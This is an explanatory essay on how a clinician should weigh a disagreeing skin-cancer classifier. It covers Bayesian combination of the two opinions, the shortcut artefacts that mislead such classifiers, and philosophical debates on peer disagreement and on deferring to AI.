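The 90% holds only if both figures include the same base rate. If developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of x and y, its 0.8 for y assumes the two are equally common. In that case, the photograph is evidence for y and divides the odds for x by four. The clinician's odds for x fall from 4 to 1, so the chance of x is 50% instead of 90%. She can't tell which answer is right from the score alone. She also has to know what mix of cases the developers used and whether anyone has since adjusted the scores for her clinic.

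With more than two possible diseases, she also needs to know how much probability each side assigns to the other's diagnosis. For each disease, she multiplies the two probabilities, divides by the base rate, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the model assigned 0.80 to melanoma, 0.13 to a nevus and 0.07 to a keratosis. Suppose the clinician assigns 0.80 to a nevus, 0.15 to a keratosis and 0.05 to melanoma. If the three diseases are equally common, the combined chance is 67% for a nevus and 26% for melanoma. A nevus is more likely, even though both sides were 0.8 confident, because the model assigned it 0.13 while the clinician assigned melanoma only 0.05.

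### When both have used the same evidence

The results in these examples depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and the clinician and the model each put its probability at 30%. If their evidence is independent, the rule gives a combined probability of 95%. If both were reacting only to the same dark patch, the second opinion adds no information and the probability is still 30%.

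To allow for overlap, imagine dividing the evidence into three parts: what both of them used, what only the clinician used, and what only the model used. If the parts are independent given the disease, and each side weighed its evidence correctly, the rule needs only one change:

combined odds for x = clinician's odds × model's odds ÷ odds from the shared evidence

The shared evidence includes the base rate, and the earlier rule is the special case in which they share nothing else. Take x and y as equally common again, with the clinician at 80% for x and the model at 80% for y:

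- If they share only the base rate, the chance of x is 50%.
- If the clinician has already used everything the model used, the odds from the shared evidence are the model's own odds. These cancel, and the answer is her 80%. This might happen if she studied the same photograph as closely as the network did and also knew that the mole had changed.
- If the model used everything she did and more, her odds cancel and the answer is 20%. This might happen if she was judging from the photograph alone and the network had picked up a pattern in it that she couldn't see.
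- If the evidence they share would by itself make x twice as likely as y, the combined odds are 0.5 and the chance of x is 33%.

The same two figures can therefore support 80%, 50%, 20% or many values in between. To know which is right, the clinician would have to know what the classifier's score was based on, but she can't because the classifier is opaque. A colleague could tell her at least part of what their own figure was based on.

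Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study what happens when people ignore this overlap. They give the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already reflects key test results, and so counts those results twice. In their mathematical model, AI advice still helps this physician when there is little overlap. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse than they would be without it, and only a much better one makes up for the double counting. With high overlap, she should never combine the AI's judgment with her own, because either she or the AI would do better alone.

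They also argue that the overlap stays roughly the same as an AI improves, provided it keeps drawing on the same pool of information. If so, a more accurate image classifier won't automatically be more independent of the dermatologist.

### What paired records can supply

The clinician can't look inside the classifier to measure the overlap, but a hospital could estimate its effects from records that include the clinician's diagnosis, the classifier's score and the eventual pathology result for each patient. The most direct method is to find past cases in which she was about 0.8 confident of x and the classifier was about 0.8 confident of y, and count how many turned out to be x. This accounts for calibration, base rates and overlap together.

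Separate records for the clinician and the AI are not enough. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof by Peng and colleagues that, apart from trivial rules, no fixed rule for combining two or more sets of calibrated confidences can guarantee results at least as good as the worst predictor's.

Direct counting soon runs out of matching cases. The German study's test set had 1,571 lesions, but only 94 that the dermatologist diagnosed as melanoma and ADAE did not. Splitting those 94 by confidence would leave a handful in each group. Statisticians have therefore built models that use all the cases, including those in which the two agreed.

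In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) ask the clinician only for a diagnosis, not a confidence figure. From past cases, they estimate how often that clinician gives each diagnosis when each disease is present, a table called a confusion matrix. They calibrate the classifier's scores with temperature scaling. For each disease, they then multiply the calibrated score by the chance that the clinician would have given her diagnosis if the patient had that disease, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

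In the German figures, dermatologists missed 26.6% of melanomas and correctly cleared 82.8% of other lesions. Suppose a dermatologist says a lesion is not melanoma, but a calibrated classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.80. The weights are then 0.80 × 0.266 = 0.213 for melanoma and 0.20 × 0.828 = 0.166 for anything else, so the chance of melanoma is 0.213 / (0.213 + 0.166), or 56%.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs that volunteers had sorted into categories such as dogs and bears. On one collection, the volunteers were wrong 4.6% of the time and the classifier 6.1%, but the combination was wrong only 2.9% of the time. On a harder collection, error rates of 10.0% and 11.1% fell to 6.6%. As few as ten labelled images were enough to make the combination more accurate than either alone, partly because the method starts by assuming that the person is usually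 right and about as accurate as the classifier. The labelled images are needed only to correct that assumption. However, ten cases might not include a single example of a rare disease.

Their work also shows why calibration has to come first. They varied only the confidence of classifiers that gave identical diagnoses. When the classifier was overconfident, the combined diagnosis nearly always matched the classifier's, even when the person was right, and when it was underconfident, the combined diagnosis nearly always matched the person's. The combination worked best when the classifier's confidence was accurate.

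The method assumes that the two opinions are independent given the truth. The German study makes it possible to check this for dermatologists and ADAE. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 14 melanomas. In fact both missed 30, probably because some melanomas look harmless to anyone. Applying the independence rule to their overall error rates gives a predicted share of melanomas for each combination of answers, which can be compared with the real one:

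| Dermatologist | ADAE | Lesions | Melanomas predicted by independence | Actual melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not melanoma | Melanoma | 359 | 39% | 40% |
| Melanoma | Not melanoma | 94 | 26% | 22% |
| Melanoma | Melanoma | 543 | 90% | 84% |
| Not melanoma | Not melanoma | 575 | 2.6% | 5.2% |

The rule did surprisingly well when the doctor and the classifier disagreed. It was furthest off for lesions that both classed as harmless, where the actual risk was twice what the rule predicted. Treating the two opinions as independent may therefore do little harm when they disagree, but a doctor who is reassured by the classifier's agreement could be making a dangerous mistake. This check uses only yes-or-no answers, so it can't show whether the rule also works when both the doctor and the classifier are very confident.

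Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) drop the assumption of independence in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* and estimate the dependence from the records. They assume that the person and the classifier each have a hidden score for every possible answer. The classifier's confidence is a direct reading of its scores, while the person's rating of low, medium or high is a rough and noisy reading of hers. The dependence they estimate is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

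They fitted it to 28,997 judgments by 145 people, who sorted deliberately blurred pictures of things like chairs, boats and cats, and to the outputs of five classifiers. The correlation between a person and a classifier was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Because people and machines made different mistakes, adding a classifier to one person sometimes helped more than adding a second person, even when the classifier was the less accurate of the two. But this worked only when their accuracy was fairly similar.

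If the same is true in dermatology, the classifier's disagreement should carry more weight than that of an equally accurate colleague, who would be more likely to share the clinician's mistakes. But identifying a chair is very different from diagnosing a melanoma, and dermatologists have shared training, which the volunteers did not.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the independence rule on real skin images, using computer programs in place of doctors. When the simulated doctor had only the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion, the combination was most accurate with the best-calibrated classifier. When the simulated doctor used the same image network as the classifier, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated one, because a well-calibrated score already reflected all the evidence in the image and adding the doctor's opinion counted that evidence again. A dermatologist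 who examines the patient probably falls between these two cases.

Another approach, called learning to defer, lets a program decide whose diagnosis to use for each case. The program has to predict when the doctor will do better than the classifier. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it generally can't make the best choice if the doctor's advantage comes from information the program doesn't have. If she knows that a mole has been bleeding and nobody has entered this in the computer, the program may send the case to the classifier even though she is more likely to diagnose it correctly.

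### From past cases to this patient

All these methods average over groups of past patients. Nalisnick and colleagues stress that calibration is always relative to some grouping, which philosophers of probability call the reference class problem. A figure can be exactly right for a large group and wrong for each of the smaller groups that make it up.

Suppose a classifier has given 1,000 diagnoses at a confidence of 0.8, and 800 were right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. But it was right for 688 of the 800 patients with light skin (86%) and only 112 of the 200 with dark skin (56%). Now suppose the clinician has a confidence of 0.8 in x and the classifier has a confidence of 0.8 in y. If x and y are equally common in both groups and the two opinions are independent, using the classifier's overall accuracy gives x a 50% chance. Using its accuracy for each group gives x a 39% chance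 in a patient with light skin and a 76% chance in one with dark skin.

The hospital could instead use smaller groups, such as patients over 70 with dark skin and a lesion on the foot. People in these groups would resemble the patient more closely, but the hospital would have fewer records of them. If it finds 20 similar cases and the classifier was right in 13, the classifier's accuracy in that group appears to be 65%. With so few cases, though, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

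A hospital can also sort its records only by what someone wrote down. If the classifier tends to be wrong when a pen mark is next to the mole, and nobody recorded which photographs have pen marks, the hospital can't learn from even a very large set of records that this patient belongs to a group for which the classifier's 0.8 is much less reliable.

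## Why can an accurate model be wrong about this patient unnoticed?

A pen mark next to a mole can change a classifier's diagnosis because, during training, a network picks up anything in the photographs that goes with the right answer, including features that have nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. According to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Geirhos and colleagues described shortcut learning as adopting rules that work on standard tests but fail when conditions change.

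### How a network learns a shortcut

Dermatologists often mark the skin with ink to show where to take a biopsy. Suppose a training collection contains photographs of 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 harmless moles, with ink in 400 of the melanoma photographs and 100 of the mole photographs. Within this collection, a photograph with ink is four times as likely to show a melanoma as a mole, so ink is evidence of melanoma. A network that multiplies the odds of melanoma by four when ink is present will have a lower penalty than one that ignores ink.

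Suppose a clinic buys the classifier, and a nurse marks every lesion before photographing it. The ink no longer carries any information about the diagnosis, but the classifier's weights are fixed, so it still treats ink as evidence of melanoma. If the rest of the photograph implies a 20% chance of melanoma (odds of 0.25), the ink raises the odds to 1 and the score to 50%.

The absence of ink also affects the score. In the training collection, 60% of melanomas and 90% of moles had no ink, so the network learns to multiply the odds of melanoma by two-thirds when a photograph has none. In a clinic that never uses ink, every melanoma gets a lower score than it should, and a doctor looking at the photograph would notice nothing odd.

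The usual tests don't reveal this. Developers typically test the classifier on part of the same collection that they set aside, where ink is also associated with melanoma, so the shortcut makes the classifier look more accurate.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately created a shortcut. The researchers added an artificial microscope-like feature to some of the melanoma images in a public collection and trained ten networks, varying the share of images with the feature. How much each network relied on it depended on that share.

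Public collections of skin images contain many features that a model could mistakenly rely on. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) labels such features in three collections. Of 19,000 images from the widely used ISIC-2019 collection, 56.8% contained hair, 32.7% dark corners and 20.3% ruler markings. Dark corners appeared in 92.0% of images in a second collection but only 1.7% in a third.

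A feature becomes a shortcut only if it is more common with one diagnosis than another. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reports that in ISIC-2019, coloured plasters tend to appear near benign lesions, and rulers and skin marks near malignant ones. A plaster could therefore lead the network to classify a melanoma as benign. Rulers are linked to cancer because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, as *CAMEO* points out.

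Some of the shortcuts a classifier learns come from a doctor's own suspicion. A clinician might put a ruler beside a mole because it worries her, then examine it closely and decide it is harmless. If the classifier then returns melanoma partly because of the ruler, she may take the result for a second opinion when it partly reflects her own first impression.

### Ink and rulers in a product on the market

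Julia Winkler and colleagues tested how ink affects a classifier's diagnoses in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign nevi) with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. The classifier, approved in Europe as a medical device, had been trained on more than 120,000 images.

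| Photographs of the same 130 lesions | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Nevi wrongly called melanoma (of 107) | Share of melanoma results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 56% |
| Ink beside the lesion | 23 | 58 | 28% |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 88% |

The ink reduced specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, more than tripling the false alarms. Since the lesions were the same each time, differences between patients can't explain the drop. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training. The cropped photographs gave better results than the ones that never had ink, so something else around the lesions, or the closer view, may also have affected the scores.

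Two years later, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, did the same for rulers. They tested a commercial classifier, Moleanalyzer-pro, on photographs of 130 lesions, with and without digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers. Without a bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars cut it to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the classifier labelled every harmless mole a melanoma. The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity, so a doctor who had seen the classifier perform well with one bar couldn't assume that it would with another.

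Those products are several years old, but newer kinds of network have the same weakness. Pahde and colleagues found shortcuts in vision transformers as well as in older networks. They reduced the networks' reliance on the shortcuts they had identified, but warn that this can also damage the networks' use of valid features.

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both text and images. Their method suggested that a small open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, treated blue and purple ink as a sign of cancer. To check, they drew dots on computer-generated pictures of plain skin. The dots raised the model's probability of malignancy on both light and dark skin when the prompt contained only the question, but only on dark skin when it also included example cases. A shortcut in such a model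 can therefore appear or disappear depending on the prompt. A slightly larger version of the model also gave lower probabilities of cancer when the background was a face or a scalp.

### What five skin classifiers responded to

Winkler's group already suspected ink and rulers. Shortcuts that nobody suspects are harder to find, and finding them was one aim of a 2023 audit by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They examined five classifiers: a re-creation of the 2017 network from Esteva's group, an academic model called ModelDerm, two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), and a lighter imitation of ADAE, the program that won the 2020 competition.

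For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network to alter photographs of real lesions. From each photograph, this network made one version that the classifier would call benign and one that it would call malignant, while changing as little else as possible. These altered images are called counterfactuals. Two dermatologists then looked at pairs of them without knowing which was which, recorded which image looked more like melanoma, and described every difference they could see.

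For all five classifiers, the most common difference was how dark the lesion was. Darker pigment generally pushed the result towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. Some classifiers also responded to an irregular pigment network, a bluish-white veil or a larger number of colours, all of which dermatologists look for. But darker pigment made ModelDerm more likely to answer benign on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on.

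Other features were harder to judge. Brown spots on the surrounding skin may show that a patient is older or has had a lot of sun, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline uses them to diagnose it. The spots pushed some classifiers towards benign and others towards malignant. Hair and skin grooves also affected some results, and might indicate where on the body the lesion is.

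DeGrave and colleagues considered lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable influences on a classifier. They confirmed the effect by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images. Making the images pinker moved the re-created 2017 network's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore push the two classifiers in opposite directions on the same mole.

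In a more recent audit, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) also found that pigment and colour affect the melanoma score. They built an image generator with a separate control for each of seven features that dermatologists score. Increasing pigmentation raised the raw melanoma score in all 21 classifiers they trained on two large public collections. In the 15 trained on the first collection, the average rise was 3.12, which multiplies a classifier's odds of melanoma by about 23. In a smaller test, changing only the overall colour shifted the raw score by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, changing the odds by a factor of about 2 to 12.

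Their paper also shows how an audit can mislead. The pigmentation control changed other features too, and by one measure it added more bluish-white veil than pigment. Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, so there was nothing about melanoma to learn. Eleven still responded more to pigmentation than to the other features tested, though weakly. An auditor who only ranked the features could have concluded that these classifiers were using a genuine sign of cancer.

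### Skin tone

In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues showed that skin classifiers were less accurate on darker skin. Their test collection, DDI, came from Stanford clinics and included a wider range of skin tones than most. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their five classifiers on DDI's melanomas and similar-looking lesions, none performed satisfactorily. DDI also contains rare diseases and differs from the training images in other ways, so skin tone may not be the only reason.

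The counterfactuals suggest how such a gap could arise. In photographs taken without a dermatoscope, darker surrounding skin shifted all five classifiers' predictions towards malignant. The effect was strongest in the imitation of ADAE, whose training images showed only light skin. DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to poor lighting. Either could harm patients with dark skin, because camera makers have often tuned their products for light skin.

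If darker surroundings raise the score, more patients with dark skin will get false alarms. This fits the earlier finding that one program cleared very few harmless lesions on the palms and soles of Black patients. But lesions there also look different from those elsewhere on the body, so the result doesn't show that skin tone was the cause.

The performance gap between light and dark skin isn't fixed in newer models either. Janizek and colleagues describe work by Xu and others on GPT-4o, an older commercial model, which did about equally well on both when asked directly. After the researchers added example cases to the prompt, it improved on dark skin and got worse on light skin. OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct showed a similar pattern. A hospital that measured the gap with one prompt would have to measure it again after changing the prompt.

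### Which patients are like this one?

A classifier's overall accuracy, like its calibration, may not hold for patients like this one. Shortcuts make this reference class problem worse, because the difference that affects accuracy may be in the photograph rather than in the patient.

In the ink experiment, the same classifier judged the same patients' harmless moles correctly 84% of the time without ink, 46% with ink, and 97% with the ink cropped out.

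A hospital might not notice the problem in its overall figures. If 5% of its photographs had ink, and Winkler's figures applied, its overall specificity would be 0.95 × 84.1% + 0.05 × 45.8%, or about 82%. That is only about two points lower than with no ink, but more than half the patients whose harmless moles were photographed with ink would get a false alarm.

Moving a classifier to a new setting can have a larger effect. Rahman and colleagues trained one on images from a collection called Derm7pt. When it was tested on other Derm7pt images, a randomly chosen melanoma had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen lesion of another kind. The chance was 67% on a different public collection.

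In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), a network named the right disease in 76.2% of standard test images but only 53.9% of photographs that patients took of themselves. The patients' photographs included poor-quality pictures and kinds of lesion missing from the training images. A doctor who receives a patient's own photograph should start from the 53.9% figure, although this is an average over blurred and sharp pictures.

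### An unfamiliar clue that turned out to be valid

A classifier should sometimes take into account the skin around a lesion as well as the lesion itself. Tschandl and colleagues found an example of this. Their network was better than human experts at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, which are rough patches of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer. They used heat maps to see which parts of the images influenced the network, and found that the skin around the lesion mattered more for actinic keratoses than for other diagnoses.

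There was a medical reason to take this seriously, although it could have been another shortcut. Years of ultraviolet light cause actinic keratoses, so the skin around them is always sun-damaged, while the skin around other lesions may not be. Tschandl and colleagues suspected that doctors miss this clue because they concentrate on the lesion.

They then taught medical students to look for sun damage in the background. Among the 189 students in the analysis, correct diagnoses of pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Correct diagnoses across all seven types of lesion rose from 55.2% to 59.1%, so the students were not just answering "actinic keratosis" more often at the expense of other diagnoses. The study had no comparison group without the training, but practice alone would probably have helped with the other lesions too, and nearly all of the improvement was in actinic keratoses.

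The experiment shows that sun damage is a useful clue for people. It doesn't prove that the network was using sun damage, because a heat map shows where the network was sensitive but not what it was responding to there. Even a valid clue can mislead in a particular case. For example, a farmer with weathered skin may have a melanoma surrounded by sun-damaged skin.

Ink and sun damage can seem like the same kind of clue to the clinician, because in both cases the classifier is responding to something outside the lesion that she wouldn't normally consider. If she accepts unfamiliar clues, she may treat a patient because of a pen mark. If she dismisses them all, she will avoid some shortcuts but also reject discoveries like the one about sun damage. She'll then follow the classifier mainly when it relies on signs she has already weighed herself, which is when its output adds least to her own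 judgment.

A model whose reasoning looks familiar to clinicians isn't necessarily more accurate either. Of the five classifiers in DeGrave's audit, Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate.

Auditors rely on experts to sort valid clues from shortcuts, and this helps. Pahde and colleagues note that unusual behaviour in a model may be clinically valid but rarely needed, so specialists have to inspect it. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* describes a multidisciplinary panel that considered whether the features behind a model's predictions reflected known biology, social circumstances or something new. But experts can recognise only what they already know about. If a feature is new, they can offer hypotheses, which someone then has to test.

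Tests settled the two cases here. In a study of 130 lesions, Winkler and colleagues found that scores rose when they added ink to the same lesions. Tschandl and colleagues started with a known cause, then checked with 189 students whether the clue helped them. A clinician with one patient waiting for a diagnosis can't run tests like these.

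## What do theories of disagreement advise?

The clinician in the opening case can't find out before treating her patient whether the classifier used a real sign of disease or a shortcut. She knows only that the classifier is about as reliable as she is and that it disagrees with her. Philosophers have long asked how a person should respond to this kind of disagreement with another human. They call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well informed and competent to answer it. On the equal weight view, a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own. On the steadfast view, she may sometimes keep her opinion despite the disagreement.

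### Why give a peer equal weight?

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who often split restaurant bills in their heads. They usually agree, and when they have disagreed, they have been right equally often. One night, one friend calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. Neither is tired, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely.

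Christensen also describes a case in which two doctors have examined the same patient and read the same records. One is 65% confident of diagnosis A and 35% confident of B, while her colleague's figures are the reverse. She knows that his reasoning tends to be slightly more reliable than hers. Christensen thinks she should treat the patient for B, even though her own reasoning still favours A, and he asks doubters what they would want if they were the patient. If a slight advantage in reliability is enough to favour the colleague's diagnosis, two equally reliable opinions should count equally.

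Christensen requires a clinician who disagrees with a colleague to judge which of them is more likely to be wrong without relying on the reasoning under dispute. She therefore can't take the disagreement itself to show that her colleague has made a mistake this time. She can argue that a classifier is likely to be wrong because the photograph has ink in it and ink misleads classifiers, since this doesn't depend on her diagnosis, but not that it must be wrong because the lesion is plainly disease x. *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (Christensen 2011) defends the requirement against the worry that it has unacceptable consequences.

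It doesn't oblige anyone to take absurd answers seriously. If her friend had said $450 each, more than the whole bill, she could dismiss his answer, because she has checked hers against common sense, which is more reliable than mental arithmetic, and he evidently hasn't. A dermatologist could likewise dismiss a classifier that labelled a shirt button a melanoma.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that favouring one's own opinion leads to absurd results. His example is two friends judging horse races, but the argument also applies to diagnoses. Suppose the clinician is 70% confident that she is right whenever she and the classifier disagree. After 100 disagreements, without having seen a pathology report for any of them, she will believe that she was right about 70 times and the classifier about 30, and so that she is the better diagnostician.

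In Elga's full statement of the view, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking about the case, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. This differs from simple averaging. The kind of disagreement includes whatever you learn about the circumstances, such as that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, but not the details of your own reasoning.

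### Why stand firm?

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence can reasonably keep her belief when a peer strongly disagrees, and that this may even be the only reasonable response. On this view, she should believe what the evidence supports, and a peer who has misread it gives her no reason to change her mind.

One of Kelly's arguments, as Christensen recounts it, compares two imaginary worlds in which people have the same arguments about a puzzle. In one, opinion is evenly divided, and in the other, everyone happens to find the same side convincing. Kelly thinks a student should be equally confident in either world, because the arguments are the same and the student in the unanimous world can work out that equally clever people might have disagreed.

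Christensen replies that an actual disagreement is evidence that someone has made a mistake, whereas everyone already knows that they could make one. If 17 expert calculators all get $45, an ordinary diner would be irrational to stay just as sure of $43, even if $43 were right. Similarly, a doctor who learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people miscalculate doses should have her figures checked, even if she turns out to be in the unaffected 1%.

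Perhaps the evidence allows a range of reasonable opinions, so that two doctors can differ without either being at fault. Christensen thinks this is hard to maintain when the choice matters. If the treatment for A is excruciating, it would be wrong to prescribe it on the basis of your 65% confidence in A while admitting that your colleague's 35% has just as much support. A difference as large as 0.8 against 0.2 would also be hard to explain as reasonable variation.

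Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* describes two people who study the same evidence and give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. According to the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. But suppose the evidence supports 0.2, and the second person recognised this. Kelly allows that she might have to become a little more confident in the hypothesis, but he finds it implausible that she must move as far as the person who misread the evidence.

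Kelly says splitting the difference would be reasonable for an outsider who knew only the two opinions. He thinks people who have studied the evidence themselves should base their conclusion on all of it, including the opinions. He calls this the total evidence view.

A patient who hears two conflicting diagnoses is in the outsider's position, but the clinician is not, because she has examined the lesion. Kelly's argument favours her only if she read the evidence correctly, and a mistaken diagnosis can feel as convincing as a correct one. She can still accept his point that comparing two numbers is no substitute for looking at the lesion again.

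### Can a classifier be a peer?

Kelly defines peers as equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. A skin classifier fails the first condition if it has only a photograph and the clinician has examined the patient. The second condition hardly applies to it. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) warn in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that ideas like intelligence and freedom from bias don't transfer easily to AI.

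Elga's definition of a peer requires only that the two parties be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagree, so instruments can qualify. Christensen imagines two friends whose watches are the same make and age and have both kept good time. One watch now shows 4:10 and the other 4:20, and neither friend should trust a watch more because it is her own. Even Kelly agrees that we should not favor either of two equally reliable thermometers, provided their readings are the only evidence.

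The two parties also don't need identical evidence. Christensen gives the example of two people who polled different but comparable samples and got conflicting results. Each should move towards the other's conclusion. Even if one sample was slightly smaller, its result would still count for a lot.

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) think being a peer takes more than getting answers right. Doctors can settle a disagreement because they base their diagnoses on reasons that a colleague can challenge. A classifier's output won't change in response to a doctor's reasons. If she could adjust its settings, she might keep adjusting them until it agreed with her. They also think that tools showing which features affected the output don't solve the problem, because the doctor has to interpret them using her own assumptions.

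Losing that exchange matters because a colleague who disagrees may find an error that the clinician would never find alone. According to the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, people are bad at evaluating their own arguments but good at finding mistakes in other people's.

A disagreement can be a reason for doubt even when neither side can explain its judgment. Christensen imagines two people who can just "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are extremely accurate, and neither knows how they do it. If they disagree about a number, each should become less confident. A dermatologist who recognises melanoma at a glance is in much the same position, whether the disagreement is with a colleague or a classifier.

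ADAE and the dermatologists in the German melanoma study were almost exactly peers by Elga's definition, since each was right in about half of their disagreements. But the circumstances of a disagreement include who gave which answer. A dermatologist like those in the study should trust her own answer somewhat more than ADAE's when only ADAE reports melanoma, since she will be right about 60% of the time. She should trust it much less than ADAE's when only she reports melanoma, since she will then be right about 22% of the time.

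### Does equal weight lead to deference?

The two researchers who devised the opening case think these theories leave the clinician in a stalemate. On their reading, the equal weight view implies that she should defer to the classifier, while the steadfast view implies that she should keep her own diagnosis. They also think she can hardly combine the two opinions, because the confidence scores may not mean the same thing and she can't examine what the classifier based its answer on.

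The philosophical debate about disagreement is unsettled, but deferring to the classifier would seem reasonable, especially for a novice clinician, because the classifier has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

Giving both opinions equal weight doesn't mean that one side defers to the other. Suppose x and y are the only possible diagnoses, and the clinician gives x a probability of 0.8 while the classifier gives it 0.2. On a simple reading, equal weight puts each diagnosis at about 0.5. If she adopted the classifier's 0.8 for y, she would be giving her own opinion no weight. Two human peers who each deferred to the other would swap diagnoses and still disagree.

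Deference makes more sense if the classifier is more reliable than she is, like the colleague in Christensen's medical case. But if it is only slightly more reliable, she should be only slightly more confident of y than of x. She might treat the patient for y while remaining very unsure. This is safer than adopting the classifier's 0.8, because a doctor who knows she is unsure is more likely to order another test or see the patient again next week.

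The argument about expert training is also weaker than it sounds. Elga accepts that if 99 peers independently reach the same answer, their opinion should far outweigh yours. But a classifier trained on diagnoses by 99 dermatologists is a single adviser. None of those dermatologists has seen this patient, and one pen mark could distort the classifier's result. Learning from so many experts may have made the classifier more accurate, but its test results would already reflect that, so the training shouldn't be counted again.

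The two researchers themselves doubt that deference is properly supported. They borrow a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who thinks it is reasonable to take someone's word if you recognise that they almost certainly know the answer and are better placed to know it than you are, and you have no evidence to the contrary. A novice may be able to recognise this about a famous specialist, but not about an opaque program that tends to be overconfident.

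The equal weight view and Kelly's total evidence view both allow the classifier's answer to lower the clinician's confidence, and neither requires her simply to adopt it. They differ on how much her confidence should change.

### Whose diagnosis should count?

A hospital also has to decide whose diagnosis to act on. Pozzi and colleagues sort the proposals into three groups: deferring to the AI, overruling it, and getting a second opinion.

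They take their main example of deference from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who argued in 2021 that a doctor has an epistemic obligation to match her verdict to that of a superior AI system. Bjerring and Busch worry about this obligation because it would conflict with patient-centred medicine. They accept that a doctor's practical know-how might excuse her from following the system, but she would have to justify the exception.

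The argument is strong if the system really is superior. Elga points out that people who trust a weather forecaster's information and judgment adopt her 60% chance of rain as their own. But if you have secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know, says the chance of rain is 5%, he argues that you should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding.

A clinician may know that a mole has doubled in size, but a classifier that accepts only a photograph can't include that fact in its probability, so she has to adjust the probability herself. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable anyway, since nobody would believe a forecaster who predicted that it would rain eggplants. Pozzi and colleagues add that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. In dermatology, software and specialists perform nearly equally well, which gives little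 support to a general duty to defer.

Other proposals, including World Health Organization guidance and the EU's AI Act, call for humans to be able to override AI systems. The argument is that whoever is responsible for a decision should control it, and that a doctor can protect patients when the software fails. But a doctor who can overrule the software still needs to know when to do so, and could defer to it every time.

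Overruling a machine can also cause harm. Pozzi and colleagues point to the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They chose an example from outside medicine because researchers have paid little attention to patients harmed when a doctor wrongly overrules an AI.

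Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If the AI's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge, another physician must give an opinion, and if the diagnoses match, she can proceed. Their argument is mainly about responsibility. A disagreement obliges the physician to justify her decision, but she can't verify the AI's diagnosis or adequately explain why she rejects it. Another physician can discuss the reasons with her and share responsibility for the outcome.

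They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can ask him about it. They think the physician shouldn't be allowed to simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. This is a good reason to bring in a second physician who can. But the dead colleague's diagnosis is still evidence that the first physician may be wrong, and so is the classifier's diagnosis, even after the second physician arrives.

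In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short article for a medical ethics blog, Kempt and Nagel describe the extra physician as a tie-breaker. That physician may not be neutral, though, since two dermatologists may make the same mistakes. It would help if the physician examined the patient before hearing either diagnosis.

Kempt and Nagel also worry that a physician might look at the AI's answer first and then work backwards to a diagnosis that matches it. They suggest software that reacts only to a diagnosis she has already made.

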